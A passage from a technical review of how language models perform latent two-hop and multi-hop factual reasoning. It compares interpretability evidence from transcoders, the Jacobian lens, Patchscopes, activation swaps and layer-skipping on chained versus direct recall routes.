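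When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with raw neurons, their software could place only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont group but the neuron graph did not. The absence of a group therefore does not necessarily mean that the model skipped the intermediate step.

Their test on addition problems gives another reason for caution. Earlier work had found that models add by combining an exact calculation with a rough estimate of size. Of the 1,885 groups that the software produced for such problems, only 12 described any arithmetic mechanism. Most just named digits. The software is good at labeling things like places, but not operations. The groups still did well on standard measures of interpretability, so a group can score well on them while explaining very little.

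### Replacing the state in a small open model

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the replacement experiment on a large scale. They also used Gemma 2 2B, but with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. To label a feature, they checked where it was active in a handful of related prompts. A feature that is active on "is" in the Dallas question might be responding to that word or preparing the next one. If it is active on different small words in other prompts, but always just before "capital", their rules label it "Say (capital)".

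They did this for a question about each of the 50 states. For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, they suppressed features from the original question and injected the matching features from the other one. For example, they would replace Indiana features with Minnesota features to try to change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. Unlike the Haiku experiments, theirs let attention change in response to the intervention.

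In 72.8% of the pairs, the model's answer changed to the capital of the new state. Random features from the same layers produced this change in 0.7% of pairs, and features chosen only for their influence in the graph produced it in 4.2%. The labels therefore carry real information about what the features do.

The 72.8% does not measure the second hop, though. For each pair, the researchers could swap any combination of the city, state and capital features, and they counted the best result. If they inject features for "Saint Paul" itself, the model can give that answer without working out the capital of anything. An appendix gives the results for each type of feature separately, at a single injection strength. The researchers ran three other kinds of question as well:

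| Question | Starting entity only | Bridge entity only | Answer only | Bridge entity and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → state → capital | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% |
| Character → book → author | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Product → company → founder | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% |
| Painting → painter → first name | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The column for the bridge entity alone corresponds to replacing Texas with California. For capitals, that swap worked about a quarter of the time. This is far above the 0.2% success rate for random features at the same strength, but much less reliable than the published Haiku result of five successes out of five. For books, the swap worked nearly two thirds of the time, and adding the author's own features barely helped. This is good evidence that Gemma finds the author through the book.

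For products, the low figure may be due more to bad labels than to a missing step. When Birardi and Paulo swapped only the company features to try to change the answer from Microsoft's founder to Oculus's founder, the model answered "Rift", an Oculus headset. The features labelled as the company had represented the product. The painting results are not very informative, because the painter's name contains the first name that the question asks for.

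The figure for states is probably too low as well, because all the swaps in the table used an injection strength of 20. When the researchers searched for better strengths in other tests, most successes came at around 2.4 or 6.9, and stronger injections often disrupted the text. However, the success criterion pushes the figure up, since it only requires the first piece of the target's name to appear somewhere in the continuation.

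In all these questions, the prompt states the relations. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) studied a variant in which Gemma 2 27B, a larger model in the same family, has to infer the relations from solved examples in the prompt. A few attention heads carry the bridge entity in this variant. This finding complements the attribution graphs, which hold attention fixed.

### A lens that averages over many contexts

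All the methods so far need a person or software to decide what a neuron or feature stands for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids this step by building one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The paper tests this method mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. To build it, Gurnee's team measured how a small change in a middle layer affects the last one. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is its final value at the same or a later position t′, then

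J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final conversion:

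lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

W and the rescaling, written norm, are the same as in the logit lens. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the two lenses are identical.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts makes the lens suitable for finding bridge entities. In the Dallas question, activity that represents Texas makes "Austin" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the same activity should mostly make "Texas" more likely. A Jacobian taken from the Dallas prompt alone would mix the two effects, while the average brings out what the activity generally leads the model to output. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, tends to skip the intermediate concept and show the answer.

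### Turning a spider into an ant

The researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then replaced "spider" with "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The exchange works as follows. Let v₁ be the lens vector for "spider" at some layer and v₂ the one for "ant". The researchers put them side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each is present in the activity h:

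c = V⁺ · h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. The result c holds two numbers. They swap these to get c′ and write them back:

h′ = h + V · (c′ − c)

If the activity contained 5 units of spider and 0.5 of ant, it now contains 0.5 of spider and 5 of ant. The part of the activity at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The researchers make this swap at every position across a range of layers.

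This answers one objection to the earlier Dallas experiments, which injected the concept at two to eight times its usual activity. Here the ant concept is only as strong as the spider concept had been. The answer also changed to 6, which requires the rest of the network to take the ant concept and look up how many legs an ant has. An answer of "ant" would not have shown this, because the lens vector for "ant" is by construction a direction that makes the model more likely to say "ant".

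Gurnee's team repeated the exchange on 50 two-hop questions, picking the replacement at random from the same category. After the exchange, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether swapping "spider" for "ant" works only because the spider vector already contains some of the answer. If "spider" overlapped with "8" and "ant" with "6", the swap would insert the new answer directly, and it would work at the same depth as swapping 8 for 6. They tried both swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model is already using the concept before it has computed the answer.

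They also tested whether the lens had found the part of the activity that matters, or just one copy among several. They represented each intermediate concept without the lens by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracting the average over all concepts. They split this vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce, which accounts for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop questions, swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%.

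Even that 28% seems to depend on the lens directions. The rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens components at their original values during the swap, so that later layers could not restore the new concept there. A bridge entity can therefore control the result even when it makes up a small fraction of the activity.

The successful swaps are better evidence about the choice between chained and direct routes than those in the first Dallas study. They left any direct route from "spins webs" to 8 intact, yet the model still gave the new answer, so the chained route was probably the stronger of the two in those questions. However, the researchers enforced the new concept at every position and over many layers, which may give it more influence than a concept normally has.

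### One concept, several relations

If a model stores separate facts and combines them, it should use the same representation of a country to find its capital, language and continent. The alternative is that it has a separate pathway for every combination.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "the capital of France is" and, in each case, replaced its internal vector for France with the one for China. The model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Later parts of the network evidently use the same vector to answer different questions about a country.

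Over a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, with four relations for each category, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers by some other means, or it may represent them in directions that the lens vectors don't capture.

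These prompts name the country, so they test a single hop and contain no bridge entity. They support the chained route indirectly, by showing that the mechanism for the second hop can use a concept supplied from outside and does not depend on the question's exact wording.

In another experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage that never named the language, and the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable inside the model in both cases, but only the answer about authors depended on it. "Texas" could likewise be readable inside a model without affecting its answer.

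### Removing whatever the lens can read

A swap tests one concept at a time. Gurnee's team also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, varying the range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply deleting the answer. Sonnet normally answers almost all the two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers.

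The model still scored about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on finding answers in a given text, and on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. At most positions in ordinary text, its next-word predictions changed much less than its answers to two-hop questions did.

Recalling a single fact can also depend on these concepts. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, the ablation pushed Sonnet well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. It also worsened translation and summarising. Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, show the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The ablation may therefore harm any task where the model has to come up with specific content itself, including two-hop questions.

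School mathematics gives a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same. The ablation did much less harm when Sonnet wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold internally, which is consistent with how a written "Texas" re-enters the network at the first layer.

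### Where the lens falls short

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only label concepts that have a single-token name in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. This makes the basic method poorly suited to bridge entities with longer names, such as many people and books. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension for phrases but expect it can be improved.

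A readout is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how the model connects them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers nearly all of them are noise. The researchers can't say whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails there, so the lens could miss a step that finished very early.

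This makes the unsuccessful swaps hard to interpret. Sonnet did not switch to the new answer in 30% of the two-hop questions. It may have used a direct route, or it may have used a bridge entity that the lens vector captured badly, which the researchers suspect explains some of the failures. The 70% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model reasons in two steps.

The researchers have no rule for predicting which tasks will depend on the concepts the lens reads. They classified tasks as flexible or automatic largely by testing them, so the distinction is more a description of their results than an explanation.

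Earlier work also found the intermediate step with a different tool. Li and colleagues, cited by Gurnee's team, used the ordinary logit lens to read the intermediate entity in two-hop questions, then redirected the answer by changing activity along the directions they had read. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, offers Jacobian lens readouts for open models. Readouts alone don't replicate the swap or ablation experiments, and all the success rates given here for those experiments come from Claude models.

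## In what order do the intermediate entity and the answer appear?

If a model uses a chained route to derive "Austin" from "Texas", it has to represent Texas in an earlier layer than the one that produces Austin. In a question with more hops, each entity should appear in a later layer than the previous entity. In 2024, researchers found roughly this order in two-hop questions. But in 2026, another team reported four-hop questions in which the final answer became readable before even the first bridge entity.

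### Scoring recall of the bridge entity

Yang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, which they call the entity recall score. For example, they computed it for "Stevie Wonder" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

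The score means little on its own, so the researchers compared it across prompts. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of", and checked whether the original wording gave Stevie Wonder a higher score. If the wording made no difference, the original would score higher half the time. At the best layer of the 7B model, it scored higher 71% of the time when they changed the song and 63% when they changed the relation. In the 70B model, the figures were 78% and 76%.

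To look for the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model treat the question more like one that names him. Let p₂ be the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt and p₁ its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Then

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one distribution predicts the other badly. The researchers calculated whether a tiny change to the vector at "Superstition", in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, would also raise consistency. It did in 64% of cases at the best layer of the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, where chance is again 50%. The second hop therefore had weaker support than the first, and it did not improve with size.

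For the 7B model, both signs appeared in 46% of cases when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. The share was much higher for some types of question. When the question asked for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, it was between 66% and 82% across the three models.

These results provide little evidence about timing. The 71% peak came in the last of the 7B model's 32 layers, so no later layer could use the information. The logit lens also tends to detect concepts late. Later studies of order therefore relied mostly on Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found better than trained classifiers at extracting attributes from early layers.

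### The first hop early, the second hop late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six open models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude some shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer without the source entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This filter would not exclude a direct route that needs all the words.

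The researchers applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity, here "Imagine", and at the last token of the prompt. They inserted each vector into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the entity as present if any continuation named it. The table gives the average layer at which this first happened in questions the model answered correctly.

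| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, at the source entity | Answer, at the end of the prompt | Bridge entity, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

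In every model, the bridge entity became readable at "Imagine" before the answer did at the end of the prompt. Biran's team also blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity at the end of the prompt. In 78% to 97% of correct cases, at least one of their methods detected relevant information moving from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers. They concluded that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers resolve the second hop.

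The last column fits this account less well. At the end of the prompt, the answer became readable before the bridge entity in three of the six models. The averages cover somewhat different questions, because each includes only the cases where Patchscopes found the entity. Still, the expected order holds in all six models only when the bridge entity is read at one position and the answer at another.

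### Feeding a late state into an early layer

If the second hop starts late, the model may already have passed the layers that store the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran a prompt, recorded the vector at one position in some layer, and reran the prompt with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the early layers process a result that normally reaches only the later ones.

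The researchers tried back-patching on questions that a model got wrong although it answered both single hops correctly. Back-patching at the source entity produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model, and back-patching at the end of the prompt did so in 36% to 62%. The researchers inferred that later layers sometimes lack knowledge that earlier layers contain.

The success rates reflect the best choice of layers for each question. Biran's team tried every pair of a later and an earlier layer, almost 500 pairs in a 32-layer model, and counted a success if any of them worked. They acknowledge that this is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows the right pair in advance. A fair baseline would be how often the same number of random changes of similar size produces the right answer. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement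 comes from trying so many pairs.

Back-patching may also help by amplifying a weak trace of "Yoko Ono" that may already be in the late vector at the end of the prompt, since that vector passes through the layers a second time. This amplification would help a direct route as much as a chained one.

Some independent evidence suggests that early layers can use results computed in later ones. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, added a mechanism that lets lower layers attend to higher-layer vectors at other positions. It improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models, without the need to pick a layer pair for each question. But a new mechanism can improve accuracy for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that the original models had too few layers left to finish their reasoning.

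### When the answer appears first

Liu and colleagues studied longer chains, giving GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the intermediate facts. For their main analysis, they kept questions where the model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. This left 233 two-hop, 133 three-hop and 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J, and 609, 330 and 275 for Llama 3. Unlike Biran's team, they did not remove questions that a model could answer from part of the prompt.

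They used the same Patchscopes prompt as Biran and colleagues and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable. The critical comparison is between the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject, which is the entity the question starts from, and the final answer at the last token of the question:

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
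|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In the two-hop averages, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as Biran's team had found. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the answer appears about 1.4 layers before the bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. If these layers marked where the network first represented each entity, the model could not have derived this early answer from the bridge entity, because the vector at the end of the question after layer 4 can't contain something that first appears at the subject in layer 5.

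The answer appears before the intermediate entity on average only in the row for Llama 3's four-hop questions. In individual Llama 3 questions, this order is also common in shorter chains. Where both entities were readable, the answer came strictly first in 37% of 258 two-hop questions, 46% of 185 three-hop questions and 70% of 116 four-hop questions. The counts are limited because Patchscopes often failed to find one of the entities.

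Liu's team explain the results by extending Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall, in which enrichment happens early and extraction happens later. They argue that in a multi-hop question, the early recall happens at several positions. The vector at the end of the question has access to the earlier words, so the model may recall the final answer directly there while it is still recalling the first bridge entity at the subject.

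They express this as a sum over possible paths:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · P(e₁ | e₀, r₀) · P(e₂ | e₁, r₁) · … + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other paths

The first term multiplies the probabilities of the individual hops, and the second accounts for direct recall of the answer. Under this account, the order that Biran's team observed reflects the most probable path in two-hop questions. The model can therefore still chain the hops, but direct recall is a competing route.

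The researchers do not measure the weights P(chain) and P(direct), so the equation can fit almost any mixture of early and late answers, and it can explain back-patching as easily as the sequential account does. In their view, inserting a late vector into an early layer simply strengthens recall of the later entities.

### Is the early answer really there?

A correct answer decoded from a shallow layer may well be noise. Liu and colleagues point out that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, and that this text may include common entities such as countries and cities. Some of these will match the right answer by chance.

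The researchers look for the first layer where an entity appears, which makes this worse because a single false match can make the entity seem to appear too early. As an invented example, suppose an answer really appears in layer 11 and each of the ten earlier layers has an independent 5% chance of a false match. The answer would then seem to appear too early in about 40% of questions.

Patchscopes can also add facts that the model recalls only in the second run. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of factual question. Patchscopes averaged 38%, while the same model averaged 64% when it received only the original text and the question, with no internal vectors. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the fact was already in the vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts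 in LLMs* (2026) cites another study in which familiar associations overrode the content of the inserted vector.

To reduce the noise, Liu's team discarded the 90% of outputs that were least similar to the question. The gap for Llama 3 on four-hop questions fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they applied this filter across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 when they applied it to each question separately. The answer still came first on average, but the size of the gap depended on how they applied the filter. The filter also can't remove every chance match, because a random guess of the right type may closely resemble the question.

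A better check would also count how often wrong answers of the same type appear. If "Canada" appears in layer 4 as often when the answer is Japan as when it is Canada, its early appearance is not evidence that the model has found the answer. If the right answer appears much more often than such alternatives, noise can't be the whole explanation.

### Direct recall or several candidates at once?

If the early answer is real, it could come from a direct route, and changing the early activity at the end of the question should then affect the output. Liu and colleagues ran the question with random noise added to the subject's initial vector, then copied individual activations from that run into a run without noise. In GPT-J, copying early activations at the final tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than copying them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of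 hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the final tokens than at the subject.

On average, the answer appears before the intermediate entity in Llama 3, where early activity at the end of the question seems to matter little. The intermediate entity appears first in GPT-J, where that activity matters more. If the reversed order in Llama 3 reflected an important direct route, we would expect the early activity to matter more there than in GPT-J. Llama 3 may represent the answer early but rely mainly on a later computation. It may also guess the answer from the relations alone, in which case disturbing the subject would not change the guess.

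A third explanation is that the model works on several possible bridge entities at once. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, studied 6,547 questions about the birthplaces of celebrities in four open models. For each question, they used the logit lens to score 117 countries in a middle layer and tried to predict the scores of all possible final answers with a fixed linear formula:

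a₂ = Q · a₁

The vector a₁ contains the country scores, and a₂ contains the answer scores in the last layer. The matrix Q depends on the type of question, such as the calling code or the capital, but not on the celebrity. On average, the formula explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores from about two thirds of the way through the network onward. The formula was fitted on real celebrities, but it also made useful predictions for invented people, about whom the models had no facts to recall.

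Shalev's team found that the country scores rose first and then fell as the answer scores rose. So the model processes the candidates in parallel, but the hops still happen in order. The team did not intervene on the candidates, so the correlation doesn't prove that the country scores produced the answers.

This kind of processing could make an answer readable before its bridge entity. For example, a model that has to name the continent where someone was born might assign 40% probability to France, 35% to Germany and 25% to Japan. Europe would then have 75%, although no country has reached half. A tool that detects only strong candidates would find "Europe" first, even though the model derived it from the countries. A model could therefore be reasoning in sequential hops even if the answer sometimes becomes readable first.

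The steps can overlap in other ways. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) found that in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, information about the next entity built up while information about the current one was still present.

### The order at one position can mislead

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared the information they could read from a model's internal activity with the information the model used. They asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, to name the capital of the US state or foreign country containing a given city. They analysed the 25 US and 30 foreign questions it answered correctly, reading the activity with the Jacobian lens.

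At the end of the US questions, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases, typically in layer 23 for the state and layer 27 for the capital. This looks like two successive hops. For foreign cities, the capital became readable in the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised a link between the city and the capital.

The interventions contradicted both impressions. When the researchers replaced the state or country at the city's name, the model gave the new capital in 92% of US and 98% of foreign pairs, so the foreign answers depended on the country despite the apparent shortcut. Replacing the state at the end of the prompt worked in at most 8% of US pairs, although the state was readable there. For the Dallas question, this second replacement made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model seems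 to have obtained the capital from the state information at "Dallas" rather than from the "Texas" that appeared just before "Austin" at the end of the prompt.

This helps explain another pattern in Liu's results. At the end of Llama 3's four-hop questions, the three bridge entities and the answer first became readable in layers 19.4, 13.2, 6.1 and 4.2 respectively, the reverse of their order in the chain. If the model uses the bridge entities elsewhere and copies them to the end later, or not at all, their order there is weak evidence of the order of the hops. This explanation doesn't apply to the comparison with the first bridge entity at the subject.

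Another defence is that the measured order may depend on the tool. In the US questions, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state at the city's name from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. The two tools differed by about 15 layers on the same model and questions, so the 1.4-layer gap in Liu's data seems unreliable. The first bridge entity may have been present well before Patchscopes could detect it.

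The swaps do not rule out a direct route for the foreign cities. The researchers added the new country at four times the measured strength of the old one, which may have overpowered a direct route that normally contributes to the answer. They also used the layer where the swap worked best. The results do show that the answer can depend strongly on the country even when the capital appears early in the model's processing at the end of the prompt.

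### Do longer chains use deeper layers?

Sequential hops should also need more layers as chains get longer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for part of the text and measured how much this changed the processing of later tokens. If e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ, their depth score is

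d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

A higher score means that the model relies more on its later layers. With 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of hops, the score did not rise as hops were added. This counts against the idea that each extra hop pushes the computation into later layers. But averaging over answer tokens weakens this evidence, and a model could also fit two or three hops into the same range of layers.

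*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoided this averaging by restricting the answer to one token. The test used short family stories in which the model had to combine two to ten relationships. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer first became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Since the stories state every relationship, the result shows that some models use more layers to combine longer chains of given facts, but not that they recall stored facts one after another.

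The clearest evidence for sequential recall comes from small models trained specifically for it. Yao and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network on facts about invented people and many four-hop questions, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. When they patched the end of the question one hop at a time, changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in still deeper layers. This is much stronger evidence of order than the first layer where a tool could read a name, because it shows what the network used at each depth.

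The same kind of test could be applied to models trained on ordinary text, though they might behave differently because they see famous entities together and have little reason to learn long chains. In Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop experiments on Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which supports sequential hops. For Liu's four-hop questions, one could replace the first bridge entity at the subject's position just after the final answer becomes readable at the end of the question. If the output changes to match the new entity, the model was still relying on the chain even though the answer was already readable. If the output stays the same even though the replacement works on the corresponding single-hop question, a direct route becomes the better explanation.

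## How do direct routes work, and when does a model take one?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to have a connection from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas. Such a direct route can work in several ways, depending on what the model learned in training. A model can also use a direct route and a chained route together, which makes both harder to measure.

### Three kinds of shortcut

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could give this answer without knowing when she was born.

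The model could use a memorised association between the entity in the question and the answer. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States. This association does not depend on the rest of the question, so it would still favour "United States" if the prompt asked about the Winter Olympics, although the 1984 Winter Games were in Yugoslavia.

The model could also guess from the relation alone, because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries. If the prompt named Adele, who was born in 1988, the right answer would be South Korea, but a model guessing this way would still answer "United States".

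A more sophisticated direct route is a learned mapping that skips the bridge entity. The model learns two relations as one, such as a mapping from any city to the capital of its state. This mapping uses the whole question, so it could work for Dallas, Oakland and Savannah, and in principle for a town that the training text never mentioned alongside its state capital. Changing the question therefore doesn't show whether the answer depended on the state. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or edit one of the facts.

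These categories overlap. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a name can reveal part of the answer, as "University of Washington" does when a question depends on the university's country. A model can use such a clue even if the university and the answer never appeared together in its training data.

### Pairs that often occur together

A model has more opportunity to memorise an association if the two names often share a text. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 questions with two to four hops and counted how often the first entity and the answer occurred together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once. The extremes were far apart:

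| Question | First entity and answer | Joint occurrences in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| What is the citizenship of Twitter's CEO? | Twitter, United States of America | 35,435 |
| Where is the headquarters of Fanta's manufacturer? | Fanta, Atlanta | 25,834 |
| Who is the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country? | Jerry Rivers, Donald Trump | 0 |

The counts include texts that mention both names for unrelated reasons. The figure for Fanta also looks too high for a soft drink and may include longer words such as "Fantastic".

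To see whether GPT-J used such associations, Ju's team compared the neurons behind its answers to multi-hop questions with those behind its answers to the single hops. They raised each MLP neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the estimated effect on the probability of the right answer. They then calculated

overlap = |S ∩ M| / |S|

where S is the set of important neurons for the single hops and M the set for the multi-hop question. If the model answers in steps, it should reuse many of the single-hop neurons. If it takes a shortcut, the overlap should be smaller.

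When GPT-J answered immediately, the overlap was 3.41% for pairs that occurred together at most ten times and 2.89% for more frequent pairs. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 3.61% and 3.46%. Ju and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are more likely for frequent pairs and less likely when the model writes out its reasoning first.

The first conclusion has better support. With both kinds of prompt, and at all three thresholds the researchers tried for calling a neuron important, frequent pairs had less overlap than rare pairs. The effect of the chain of thought was less consistent, since at the lowest threshold it slightly reduced the overlap for rare pairs. All the overlaps are very small. Even for rare pairs, where a memorised association is unlikely, only about 3% of the single-hop neurons were also important for the full question. The measure is therefore weak evidence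 of how often GPT-J takes a direct route.

The arrangement of the training text may matter in addition to the number of joint mentions. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a model that sees two linked facts together in training can learn to go straight from the first entity to the last. If the facts appear in separate documents, neither document links those two entities.

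Liu and colleagues suggest that direct recall also matters more in weaker models and longer chains, where reliable hop-by-hop reasoning is less likely to be the main route. Their evidence about weaker models comes from comparing GPT-J with Llama 3 8B. These two models differ in much more than strength, so the comparison is not enough to establish a trend.

### Tasks with and without a readable intermediate answer

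Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in 18 kinds of two-step task. Nine are factual, such as finding the country a landmark is in and then that country's capital. Three involve translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish, German or French. Four involve arithmetic, and the last two involve spelling and colours.

Each prompt gives ten solved examples, such as film titles followed by years, and then a new title, without stating the relations. The researchers left the relations out because they thought naming them might encourage the model to work in steps. Direct routes may therefore be less common in ordinary questions, which do name the relations.

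They concentrated on a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, and on examples where it got both the single steps and the whole task right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank every token in the vocabulary and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer's first token:

reciprocal rank = 1 / rank

The reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer's token is 1 if the token ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. The researchers used the highest value at any position in the query and any layer to measure how clearly the model represented the intermediate answer.

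When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, as from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico", the English opposites became readable before the Spanish answers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, as from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the directors never became readable. Nearly every example in these two tasks followed the pattern for its task. The examples varied much more when the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result.

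Across all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the share was between 77% and 85%. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret this split as reflecting two mechanisms, a compositional one that computes the intermediate answer and a direct one that shows no sign of it.

The measure exaggerates this split. Only ranks 3 to 10 give a score between the two clusters (at least 0.1 but below 0.5), so 92% of examples would fall into one cluster or the other even if the intermediate answer were equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Some tasks fall almost entirely at one end, which is more informative than the split itself.

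A low score is also weak evidence that the model skipped the step, given the limits of the logit lens. The researchers found broadly similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, but that version also tests for a single token, such as the first part of a director's name.

Models were not much less accurate on tasks where the intermediate answer was hard to find inside the model. How easily it could be found accounted for only about 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. A learned mapping could be a good way to answer a familiar type of question, although *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, treats shortcuts as a poor imitation of reasoning. That description does fit a guess based on the relation.

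### One arrow from every question to its answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why a model takes a direct route for some tasks and not others. Their explanation involves the embedding vector e(x), which represents an input token x before any layer has acted on it, and the unembedding vector u(y), which the network uses to score an output token y.

A task is a translation in embedding space if adding the same vector t to any input's embedding leads approximately to the right answer:

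u(y) ≈ e(x) + t
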